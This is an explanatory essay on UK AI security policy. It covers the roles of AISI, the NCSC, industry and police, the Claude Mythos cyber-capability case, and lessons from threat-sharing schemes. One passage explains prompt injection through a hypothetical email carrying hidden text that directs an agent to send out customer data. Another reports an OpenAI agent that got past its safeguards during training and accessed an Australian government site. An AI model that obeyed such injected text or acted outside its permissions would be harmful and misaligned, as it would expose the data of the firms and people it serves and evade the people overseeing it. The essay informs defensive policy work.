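# Why governments cannot secure AI alone: the roles of security agencies, industry, universities and police, with the UK as the main case

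## What does it mean to say that governments cannot secure AI alone?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One frontier model can draft a contract, find a fault in a program and explain a chemical reaction, whereas most older AI systems had a single function, such as reading number plates. A few companies, most of them American, build frontier models. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

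Many customers now use the models as AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using software tools. An agent can open web pages, run programs and send messages, and it chooses each step based on the results of earlier ones. Agents "can perform complex tasks with little human supervision", according to the Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). This matters for security because a person can ignore a mistake in a chatbot's text, whereas an agent acts on its mistakes.

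AI security is protection against serious harm from AI, whether the harm comes from people misusing it, from attacks on AI systems or from AI systems acting outside human control. It is a narrower idea than "AI safety". In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, deliberately narrowed the British government's focus when he renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's scientists would study whether AI could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons, assist cyber-attacks or undermine human control. They would not rule on free speech or on what counts as bias. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of harms. Its three categories are malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks",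 the broad social harms of widespread AI use (summarised in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy). Most of those broad harms fall outside AI security.

### Three kinds of threat

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Kyle described a 2024 case in which attackers used live deepfakes (synthetic video that imitates a real person) to pose as bank officials on a video call and stole $25 million. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, disclosed in October 2026 that his teams had caught some terrorists using AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods, according to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). McCallum worries most that AI will help with biological weapons, which had "not yet" happened, according to LBC's *AI could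 give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*.

AI systems can themselves be the target of an attack. Suppose a firm lets an AI agent read incoming email and look up customer records. An attacker sends an ordinary-looking enquiry containing a line of white text on a white background, with an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. Employees don't see the line, but the agent processes it with the rest of the message and may follow it, because it has no fully reliable way to tell the firm's instructions from a stranger's. This is called prompt injection. Other attackers might corrupt the data a model learns from, or steal the model.

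AI can also cause harm that nobody intends. In 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website and accessed private data. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, raised the incident at a press conference in October, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the site held health statistics and that the model had got past its safeguards during training. The Australian government knew of no personal medical records that the agent had reached and had no evidence of wider damage. Full loss of control would be much worse. The security professionals' association ASIS International, summarising Bengio and colleagues, describes it as a hypothesised situation in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control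 is expensive or even impossible. The Australian intrusion resembled this on a small scale, in that an agent went where it had no permission to go.

The distinction matters because each threat calls for a different responder. Police and intelligence officers can pursue the culprit behind a deepfake fraud. The firm with the hijacked email agent has to repair its own system, whoever wrote the message. When an agent strays during training, there may be no criminal, and the developer's staff are best placed to explain what happened. But the three can look identical at first. An administrator who finds an AI agent inside a hospital network will not know whether a gang sent it, someone hijacked it, or it got in without anyone directing it to. There will also be little time to find out. The Cabinet Office expects that a major incident involving agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the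 emergencies governments usually plan for.

### Who is involved

The UK has three intelligence agencies. MI5 works against threats at home, MI6 gathers intelligence abroad, and GCHQ intercepts communications and, through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises the country on defending its computers. The agencies have secret knowledge of who means the country harm, and MI5 now houses a joint AI Threat Assessment Centre to apply that knowledge to AI. AISI has different expertise. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that it employs more than 100 technical specialists. They test what frontier models can do and how well the safeguards hold, before public release where possible.

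AI companies build the models, decide when to release them and can see much of what their customers do with them. Other businesses, from banks and water suppliers to small software firms, own most of the systems that attackers would want to break into. Universities train specialists who are in high demand and publish research that outsiders can check. Police forces investigate crimes and deal with victims, and the National Crime Agency (NCA) leads on serious and organised crime.

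### The claim itself

"Government cannot do this alone," Narayan wrote in the same statement of 12 October 2026. "This" has a narrow meaning here, because the sentence opens a passage about cyber security in ordinary companies, and Narayan next asks every boardroom to take the subject seriously. Earlier in the statement, Narayan also wrote, "We cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies". The minister's position is therefore that the state needs the companies, but also needs enough expertise of its own to avoid having to take their word for things.

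"Alone" also has several meanings. It can mean one country without other countries. Narayan used it this way in a speech on the same day, arguing that no country can isolate itself because developers distribute increasingly capable models openly. It can mean a government without the private sector. It can also mean a government without the public, as implied when McCallum called for a "true whole-of-society effort" on national resilience, which covered sabotage, social cohesion and the power grid as well as AI. Someone could accept that governments cannot secure AI alone in one of these senses and reject it in the others. The subject here is mainly the second sense, a government without the organisations inside and outside its borders that build, run, study and police the technology.

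To say that governments cannot secure AI alone is to say that protecting against serious harm from AI requires some actions that no public body can carry out with its own staff, information and systems. This claim is about ability, and it leaves open who should lead, who should pay and whether anyone should have a legal duty.

How far the claim holds depends on the action. In principle, a rich state could buy out its AI companies or build its own frontier model, then test and contain models without asking anyone. For the UK that is mostly theoretical, since the leading developers are foreign. Narayan acknowledged that much of the technology on which Britain's economy and security will depend "is being developed outside this country", as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Defending ordinary computer systems alone would be harder still, because even a government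 that owned every frontier model would need hospitals, shops and logistics firms to install security fixes, unless it also ran those organisations.

### Four ways a state can act

A state can respond to a threat with its own employees. It can command others by law and punish those who disobey. It can convene independent organisations, which means bringing them together around shared priorities, information and tasks without giving them orders. Or it can let them decide what to do, and rely on their commercial interest and conscience.

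British policy in the autumn of 2026 included examples of all four. The state did the work itself, though with models built by private companies, when government teams used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that a central monitoring service had also cut the time departments took to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, is an example of command because it would regulate essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. An example of convening was the meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, where the King brought leading AI developers together and the government argued that AISI should keep its early access to new models. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes a more settled example,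 Cyber Shield, a five-year programme of automated national defence for which the NCSC supplies the platform and data and industry builds the tools.

Developers still largely decided whether to release their models. Narayan said companies should not release a system if they could not adequately control the risks, but the announcement set no penalty for those that did. The US government had gone further in leaving decisions to the companies and, according to LBC, wanted them to regulate themselves.

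Of these four options, "cannot act alone" rules out only the first, and only as a complete answer, since the state can still do a great deal of the work. The premise is compatible with command, because when a law obliges a water company to report an attack, the company does the reporting. It is also compatible with convening, which involves others too, and with leaving matters to others, since the state then isn't trying to do all the work itself. The premise alone therefore doesn't justify either a company's call for voluntary cooperation or a campaigner's call for a law. Both need further premises about whether companies will cooperate when it costs them money, whether officials know enough to write sensible rules, and how far a British law reaches a firm in California.

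People disagree about those premises. In a House of Commons exchange in May 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026), a member asked whether the government's reliance on voluntary commitments through AISI was insufficient, and wanted enforceable, internationally agreed standards instead. The minister, Narayan, pointed to existing regulation of AI at the point of use and to new powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content. They differed over how much the state should mandate and at which point, though neither proposed that it work alone. The member had the most advanced systems in mind, while the minister's examples concerned what people do with AI and what chatbots produce.

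Command also depends on the state's own abilities, more than its advocates sometimes admit. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) draws this lesson from the textile mills of the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect child workers, but they achieved little because nobody could enforce them. The factory inspectorate of 1833 began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. This history supports Narayan's case for AISI, since a government with no one able to examine a model cannot tell whether its developer has obeyed a rule about it. It supports the critics equally well, because the inspectors of 1833 had laws to enforce. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the October package contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", ITPro reported. Agreeing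 that responsibility is shared also leaves open how to divide it. Polo added that any duty to report incidents might fall only on the operators of essential services, who are the likely victims, and not on AI companies.

### How the claim developed, 2023 to 2026

Three years earlier, *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023) put more emphasis on government leadership. It was written for UK policymakers in August 2023 on behalf of the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues wrote that the UK could not protect its population "in isolation" because AI harms cross borders. They gave the private and charitable sectors a "critical role" but concluded that governments "must be at the forefront". They feared that while experts disagreed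 about which risks should take priority, the loudest voices, often in industry, would bend policy to their own interests. They recommended gathering a wide range of experts at the coming summit, designing assessments of new models jointly with industry, and exploring licensing, registration and legal liability.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park that November, with officials from 27 countries and a strong company presence. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, welcomed the companies' involvement because no set of rules was likely to work without their agreement. But they also noted that company influence had helped to shift the discussion towards catastrophic risks and away from more immediate ones such as election disinformation. Any government that brings together the firms it worries about faces the same problem.

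By early 2025 ministers were describing the state's own work partly in terms of the partnership, and Kyle called AISI's testing "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier companies. The "whole of society" wording came from general emergency planning. In the Resilience Action Plan of July 2025, a response to pandemic, war and cyber crime, the Cabinet Office (2025) set an objective to "enable the whole of society to take action".

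The two strands met in 2026. In April the security minister told a cyber security conference that neither industry nor government could close the gap alone (Jarvis, 2026, *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*). Liz Kendall, as technology secretary, said every business had "a part to play" because attackers go where defences are weakest, Computer Weekly reported. Americans were reaching similar conclusions after Anthropic released Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws. A writer for War on the Rocks noted that several US proposals called for more structured channels for government and industry to share information about AI threats. On 12 October Narayan argued for a "whole-society approach" to resilience against AI risks, in the Cabinet Office's paraphrase. McCallum used nearly the same words about national security the next day, and the NCSC applied them to cyber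 security in November.

The government still intended to lead. In October 2026 Narayan was promising to use "every power at our disposal" and to legislate wherever necessary. But the role proposed for everyone else had changed. In 2023 Janjeva and colleagues wanted people outside government mainly for their knowledge and their help in designing good practice. The ministers of 2026 wanted them to act, above all by defending their own systems. That is a much larger request, and it goes to many more organisations, most of which have never built an AI model.

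The government has been slow to put this request in writing. Narayan told Parliament that a National Cyber Action Plan would carry the "national call to action" to businesses. Officials first planned to publish it by the end of 2025, then postponed it in July 2026 amid Keir Starmer's resignation as prime minister. After another delay in November, they were aiming for 9 December, according to *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026).

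## Why can a security agency not deal with AI threats by itself?

The clearest official account of why the government needs outside help is Jarvis's speech as security minister at the CYBERUK conference in Glasgow on 22 April 2026. Jarvis said the government's role was to set the standard, share intelligence, and offer support and guidance, but that no government could make each organisation's security decisions for it. He said industry could not replicate the classified intelligence the state had built up over decades, and the state could not replicate industry's commercial speed or its engineers' ability to build at scale.

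Four factual claims support this argument, though the evidence is better for some than for others. Private firms, most of them foreign, build the frontier models. Those firms also have most of the skilled people and computing power. Private owners run most of the networks that attackers want to enter. Finally, attacks move faster than official procedure.

### Models, people and computing power

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 "notable" AI models from 2025. Companies working without academic partners produced 87 of them, and universities produced one. US institutions contributed to 50, Chinese institutions to 30 and British institutions to one. The count comes from a hand-picked catalogue that also considers influence on research, so it is incomplete and covers more than the most advanced models. Still, it leaves little doubt that companies do most of this work, mainly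 outside the UK. The developers of 80 of the 95 models did not release their training code, which limits what an outside agency can learn from published material. The Indian Express reported that even AISI's researchers get no information about how companies train the leading models.

Computing power has also shifted towards private companies. Their share of global AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. The total power of public computing clusters grew 1.8-fold a year over that period, but that of private clusters grew 2.7-fold because companies spent more. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

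The evidence on staffing is thinner. The Indian Express found that AISI pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and that many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some call their time there a "tour of duty". So a state can hire about a hundred specialists for a while if they believe in the mission. That is enough to examine a frontier model, but probably not to build one.

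### Networks and speed

*Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, divides the contest with attackers into three spaces. The "far" space is the attackers' own territory, where the state uses intelligence, sanctions, law enforcement and its own hacking. The "mid" space is shared infrastructure, such as cloud services and open-source software (code that anyone may use and modify). The "near" space is the target's own network, where Horne could only urge company boards to understand their exposure and prepare.

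Most successful attacks in the NCSC's review of 337 incidents used familiar weaknesses, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). Even state-linked intruders often got in through flaws that already had a fix. An agency can announce a fix, but the network's owner has to install it. When the owner's defences fail, the damage can spread to other companies. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the carmaker more than $260 million in direct losses and also hit its suppliers, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*.

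Jarvis also pointed to the number of attacks, saying that the NCSC had handled over 200 nationally significant incidents in a year, more than double the year before. But techUK reported that the NCSC's next annual review counted 80. The argument from ownership doesn't depend on a rising count, though, since it would hold for a single serious attack.

A security agency's main difficulty is that it cannot repair a network it does not run, however quickly it works. Its slowness also matters, but is easy to overstate. By May 2025 attackers were already exploiting some newly disclosed flaws within days, and British officials expected AI to shorten that time further, according to DIGIT. AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two later models beat even the faster trend, according to The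 Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Jarvis concluded that nobody can fight "a machine-speed threat with human-speed bureaucracy". But many companies are slow too, or there would be fewer old flaws to exploit.

### What only the state has

An AI company cannot intercept a foreign government's communications or run an agent inside a terrorist group. When it closes a suspicious account, it will rarely know whether the account belongs to a student or a hostile state, but an intelligence agency sometimes will.

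The state also has the legal power to arrest, prosecute, sanction and forbid. The American government used such a power in June 2026, when its export controls on two Anthropic models cut off British users for three weeks. *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, by Coleman and Lawrence, treats the episode as a warning about dependence.

A government body that sells no AI models can judge them without the developer's obvious motive to exaggerate their power or play down their dangers. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, told The Indian Express that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Ministers have motives of their own, including pride in British institutions, but voters can remove them and Parliament can question them about what they knew.

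### The Mythos case, April 2026

On 7 April, 15 days before Jarvis's speech, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control.

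Anthropic kept the model from the general public. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. The aim was to fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. According to Anthropic, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed on the day of the announcement.

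The AI Security Institute (AISI) was the only government body outside the US with access to Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Indian Express, and it published results within six days. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded on 73% of expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete any of these expert-level tasks before April 2025. AISI also tested Mythos on The Last Ones, a simulated company network it had built, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to go from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to do this. Mythos took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged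 16.

AISI could not say whether Mythos would beat a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. Kendall (2026), in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, was less careful, saying that AISI had "tested and verified" Anthropic's claims. AISI had confirmed that the model could attack practice networks, but its published tests did not check the thousands of flaws in real software.

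Later evidence mostly supports the alarm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and found Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend at turning known flaws into working attacks. The main uncertainty is whether it was also much better at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on finding flaws had also jumped, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones for the same money. In curl, which is heavily audited networking software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

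British ministers acted before any of that was known. On 15 April, in an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), they asked boards to discuss cyber security regularly and rehearse for a serious attack. They asked companies to obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate in basic protections, and to ask the same of their suppliers. Companies were also asked to follow NCSC advice and join its free Early Warning service. The ministers said that the defences against AI-driven attacks were the ones officials already recommended against ordinary attacks.

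A week later, Jarvis announced a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge in the CYBERUK speech, based on the same three requests. According to the UK Government, a fellow minister had already written to more than 180 leading businesses about the pledge, and £90 million over three years would help smaller firms and others improve their defences. Jarvis also invited AI companies to help build a national cyber defence. The warning became less precise when Ofcom, the communications regulator, repeated it to operators of essential services. Kendall and Jarvis had called Mythos "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any earlier model that AISI had assessed, whereas Ofcom called it "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws.

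In those two weeks, the state contributed mainly by checking a company's alarming claim and spreading the news with an authority the company lacked. That was useful, and six days was fast. But a private firm had discovered the problem, AISI could test the model only because Anthropic let it, and thousands of other organisations had to do the repairs.

### Why companies cannot do it alone either

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about itself, writing that no one organisation could solve these problems alone. One economic reason is that security is often a public good. People benefit from it whether or not they have paid for it, so everyone is tempted to let others pay.

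How badly this turns out depends on how people's efforts combine, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer explained in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). Sometimes only the total matters, as with donations to a fund. Sometimes the smallest contribution decides the result. If each household on a low island builds its own stretch of sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Sometimes the largest contribution decides it, as when several missile batteries fire at one incoming warhead and a single hit is enough. Hal Varian applied these cases to the reliability and security of computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), calling them total effort, weakest link and best shot.

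For example, a hospital, its software supplier and the small firm that runs its payroll might have connected systems and put 9, 6 and 2 units of effort into security, respectively.

| How efforts combine | Protection now | If the hospital adds one unit | If the payroll firm adds one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort (9 + 6 + 2) | 17 | 18 | 18 |
| Weakest link (the lowest) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Best shot (the highest) | 9 | 10 | 9 |

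Suppose a unit of effort costs any of them £10,000 a year, and each extra unit of protection saves the hospital £30,000, the supplier £15,000 and the payroll firm £4,000. Under total effort, the hospital and the supplier would each gain by adding a unit, but each would rather the other did. Under best shot, the hospital pays for the extra protection and the others benefit for free. Under weakest link, only the payroll firm can increase protection. One more unit from it would save the three organisations £49,000 in total, but the firm would spend £10,000 to save itself £4,000. It therefore does nothing, and whatever the hospital spends above the second unit is wasted.

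Mythos involved more than one of these cases. Finding a flaw in shared software is close to the best-shot case, because one capable searcher can find it for everyone. Anthropic and its partners did this well. Installing the fix is closer to the weakest-link case wherever networks connect. Finding flaws makes installing fixes more urgent, because attackers can learn from each published fix where to look on machines that still lack it. In May the NCSC warned of a coming "patch wave" of urgent updates (Paganini, 2026, *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*).

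Restraint among AI developers is also a weakest-link problem. Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back protected the public only until another company released an equally capable model. By 28 April, Kendall was telling an audience that OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and that openly available models were following quickly. Anthropic has no power over its rivals, whereas a government has some power over at least those within its reach.

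The example simplifies real networks, where a bakery with bad passwords endangers a hospital only if something connects them. Kendall and Jarvis described a slightly different problem when they wrote that attackers go where defences are weakest. In their case, a firm that improves its defences may send the attacker to another firm, so its caution can harm others, whereas in the weakest-link case it can only help.

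### Persuasion or compulsion

None of this shows that convening works better than compulsion. Several remedies would get the payroll firm to add the extra unit of security. The hospital could pay for the unit itself and still be £20,000 better off, or it could make better security a condition of the contract. The state could offer a subsidy, or require the unit by law and fine the firm for refusing. Compliance would leave the firm £6,000 worse off, so any larger fine would be enough if the firm were certain to face it.

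A voluntary scheme is weak here because the least secure organisation may not join. If the hospital and the supplier sign a pledge but the payroll firm ignores it, protection stays at 2 even though two-thirds of the group has joined. Organisations whose boards already worry about security are the most likely to sign. The NCSC's review for 2026 recorded almost 20% growth in Cyber Essentials certificates and 52% growth in Early Warning enrolment, according to techUK. That is good growth for a voluntary programme, but it only measures the organisations that joined, and in a weakest-link system those that didn't join matter more. The pledge's supply-chain requirement is the part that best addresses this problem, because it gives the hospital a reason to press the payroll firm on security.

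Commentators had doubts about the voluntary approach before Mythos. Jarnecki (2025), of the defence think tank RUSI, noted a 50% rise in the most serious incidents and wrote that the NCSC was doing what it could "within its limited mandate". In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie recalls that Labour promised in 2024 to put binding rules on the few companies building the most powerful models. At the time, the case for such rules relied on abilities that AI might one day have, and Ritchie argues that AI now has them.

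The facts behind Jarvis's argument support persuasion for AI developers but legal requirements for the owners of British networks. The leading developers are foreign, so Britain may struggle to enforce orders against them. Government is also short of expertise, and officials who can't judge a model will write poor rules for it. But British law applies to most owners of British networks, and an official needs no rare skill to ask whether a company has installed last month's updates. A law can take years to pass, which is a reason to use persuasion, but once it is in force companies know what to do without waiting for a meeting.

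### Could the state build or take over frontier AI?

If the state lacks models, engineers and computers, it could try to acquire them. BAE Systems' *Why the UK needs its own ‘Frontier’ AI model* (2026) calls for a frontier model built and hosted entirely on UK soil, so that the country would still have advanced AI in the worst circumstances. BAE Systems is the UK's largest defence company and might well profit from such a project, but American export controls somewhat strengthened its argument later in the month the paper was published.

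The usual explanation is a lack of money. Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) argues that Britain cannot match the scale and capital of the US or China, and should instead set up a national laboratory to adapt open-source models. *Sovereign AI*, the government's investment programme, has £500 million to invest in British companies. By comparison, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a future in which computing clusters and training runs cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, which only the biggest technology companies, national governments or an alliance of states could afford. Coleman and Lawrence propose the cheaper option of keeping enough computing power under British control to run critical services if foreign models become unavailable, with open-source models as a fallback. This would limit the damage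 from a cut-off, but British defenders would still be using weaker models than the best-equipped attackers for as long as open models trail the frontier.

The larger proposal is to nationalise the AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett had made a fuller case in May, summarised in The Business Times' *Who should own AI?*. They argued that AI, like nuclear power, belongs under state control because it has both civilian and catastrophic uses. They added that a few firms could turn economic power into political power, and that the public had already paid for much of the underlying research.

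The Business Times replies that states can fence and inspect uranium, whereas AI is code and know-how that has already spread across laptops and borders. State ownership might also slow the experiments that produce breakthroughs. The spread of AI is a strong argument against nationalising all of it, but a weaker one against taking over development of the most capable models, because training them requires huge data centres that are about as hard to hide as a nuclear reactor, and five companies own most of the computing power. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), objects more broadly that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety and jobs. That pattern is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't settle whether the fear is justified this time.

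Partial control is more likely than seizure, and it has influential supporters. According to Dolan, in *Automatic for the people?*, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026 that the US government take 50% stakes in the big AI companies, and President Trump, whose administration already held 10% of the chipmaker Intel, showed interest in public shareholdings. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation in this partial sense has already begun, through equity stakes, subsidies and national-security vetoes. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that a government could gain similar control without formally taking ownership. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a full national project would probably also have to stop everyone else from building comparable systems, by absorbing friendly projects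 and blocking hostile ones.

Only a few governments could attempt that, and Britain's is not one of them. If the US government did, Britain would depend on a foreign government rather than on foreign firms, as it does now.

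## What does experience in other security fields show?

A government that cannot own AI developers has to work with them. British governments already work with outsiders against hackers, money launderers, terrorists and people who might build biological weapons, because all of these groups rely on services run by private firms. The results are mixed, and few people have measured them well.

Activity is much easier to count than prevention. Suppose the police warn ten banks about a money launderer, and one bank finds and closes the launderer's account. The police can report one alert, ten recipients and one closure. But if the launderer then opens an account at an eleventh bank, the laundering continues. To find out whether the alert helped, someone would have to estimate how much laundering would have happened without it. Hardly anyone attempts this, so most published figures are counts of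 members, messages and, at best, arrests.

### Cyber security

In the UK, the NCSC sets the technical priorities for cyber defence and brings in people from industry to help. Its secondment scheme, Industry 100, places company employees in NCSC teams for between one day a week and one day a month. Companies take part voluntarily. They continue to pay their secondees, which the NCSC says keeps the scheme independent, and every secondee needs a security clearance. The agency learns how banks or energy companies run their systems in practice, and secondees return with a better understanding of the threat.

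The scheme had 160 participants in October 2025, its highest number so far. If all of them came one day a week, they would amount to only 32 full-time staff, and at one day a month to about eight. NCSC hosts rated more than 80% of secondees as at least "valuable" to their work, but the hosts had picked the secondees and got them free, so a low score would have been surprising. A better sign of the scheme's value is that secondees helped to develop Share and Defend, through which the NCSC passes data on malicious websites to internet providers, which can then block the sites.

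The NCSC also warns organisations directly through its Early Warning service. According to techUK, the service matched more than 50 million events to organisations in a year, though that figure mostly shows how much suspicious traffic there is. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives a smaller but more informative figure of 8,500 organisations warned that an attacker might already be inside their systems. Some of them presumably removed the intruder before any serious damage, but there is no published count.

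American companies have shared security warnings within their industries since the late 1990s, through bodies called information sharing and analysis centres. A bank that receives a new kind of fraudulent email reports it to the financial sector's centre, whose analysts can remove the bank's name and warn the other members. Members fund that centre through fees, so they decide what it works on. The centre for state and local governments relied heavily on federal money. When Washington ended the funding in September 2025, the centre had to start charging its members, many of them small towns with little to spend on security.

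The best-documented failure is Automated Indicator Sharing, a scheme run by the US government. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 required the Department of Homeland Security to set up a way for companies and government to exchange threat data, and the department's cyber agency, CISA, launched the scheme the following year. A participant's computer submits an "indicator", such as the address of a server that sends out malicious software. The system passes it to the other participants in a machine-readable form, so that their computers can block the server automatically. Joining is free and voluntary.

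These are some of the yearly totals in the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Sharing had collapsed by 2022, mostly because one federal agency withdrew. That agency had supplied about nine million indicators and had security concerns about transferring its data. Participation fell for other reasons. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, the inspector general found in 2024 that CISA had no strategy for recruiting members and had stopped promoting the scheme in May 2022 without explanation. At least one major organisation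 found out about the scheme only through its own research.

The number of indicators shared through the scheme had nearly recovered by 2024, but only about a third as many organisations were taking part as in 2020. A single cyber security platform, which joined in March 2024, supplied 89% of the indicators in the public feed and 83% of those in the federal one.

Even the peak of 12 million indicators in 2020 is doubtful evidence of success. An earlier inspection covering 2019 and 2020, reported in Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*, found that the information was not always good enough to identify and stop threats. For example, a server address is not much use if the attacker has moved to another server, or if nobody explains what the address was used for. Yet WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire*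 still cited that figure in September 2025 to show that the law had increased sharing.

In its latest review the inspector general asked 135 participants what they thought of the scheme. Ten replied, all private organisations, and the participants it interviewed said the system was useful. This is some evidence in the scheme's favour, though people who find a service useless are less likely to answer a questionnaire about it. The scheme costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. No one has published an estimate of how many attacks it prevented.

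The 2015 law leaves information sharing voluntary but removes reasons not to share, mainly by protecting companies from lawsuits over what they share and exempting the sharing from competition law. Congress passed it for ten years and has struggled to renew it. It lapsed during the autumn 2025 government shutdown and again briefly in early 2026. It now runs only until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend it to 2035, but in early November the Senate had not begun debating its own version. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) identifies Senator Rand Paul, who wants the renewal to address free speech, as the main obstacle to a longer extension.

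It is uncertain how much the protections matter. The first lapse seems to have had little effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. Companies may care less about the protections than their lobbyists say, or they may have expected Congress to restore them retroactively, as it did. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the law with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that targeted American telephone networks. Companies and the FBI did work together on that case and shared what they learned with 80 other countries. It is less clear whether they would have done less without the law, and Wiley Rein advises companies that benefit from it.

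### Financial crime

The state has more power in financial crime because it can compel banks to report. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 and the Terrorism Act 2000, banks and other regulated firms commit an offence if they suspect money laundering or terrorist financing and fail to tell the National Crime Agency's financial intelligence unit. The Home Office's *Economic crime information sharing (accessible)* (2026) records 866,616 of these suspicious activity reports in the 2025 reporting year.

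The Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce (JMLIT) adds voluntary information sharing. The police and banks set it up in 2015 because a bank filing a report usually has only part of the relevant information. An investigator can bring a suspect's name to the taskforce, and the member banks can search their records, which may reveal accounts the police did not know about. Section 7 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 permits this by allowing information to pass to and from the NCA. The taskforce now has more than 200 members, including telecoms and technology companies.

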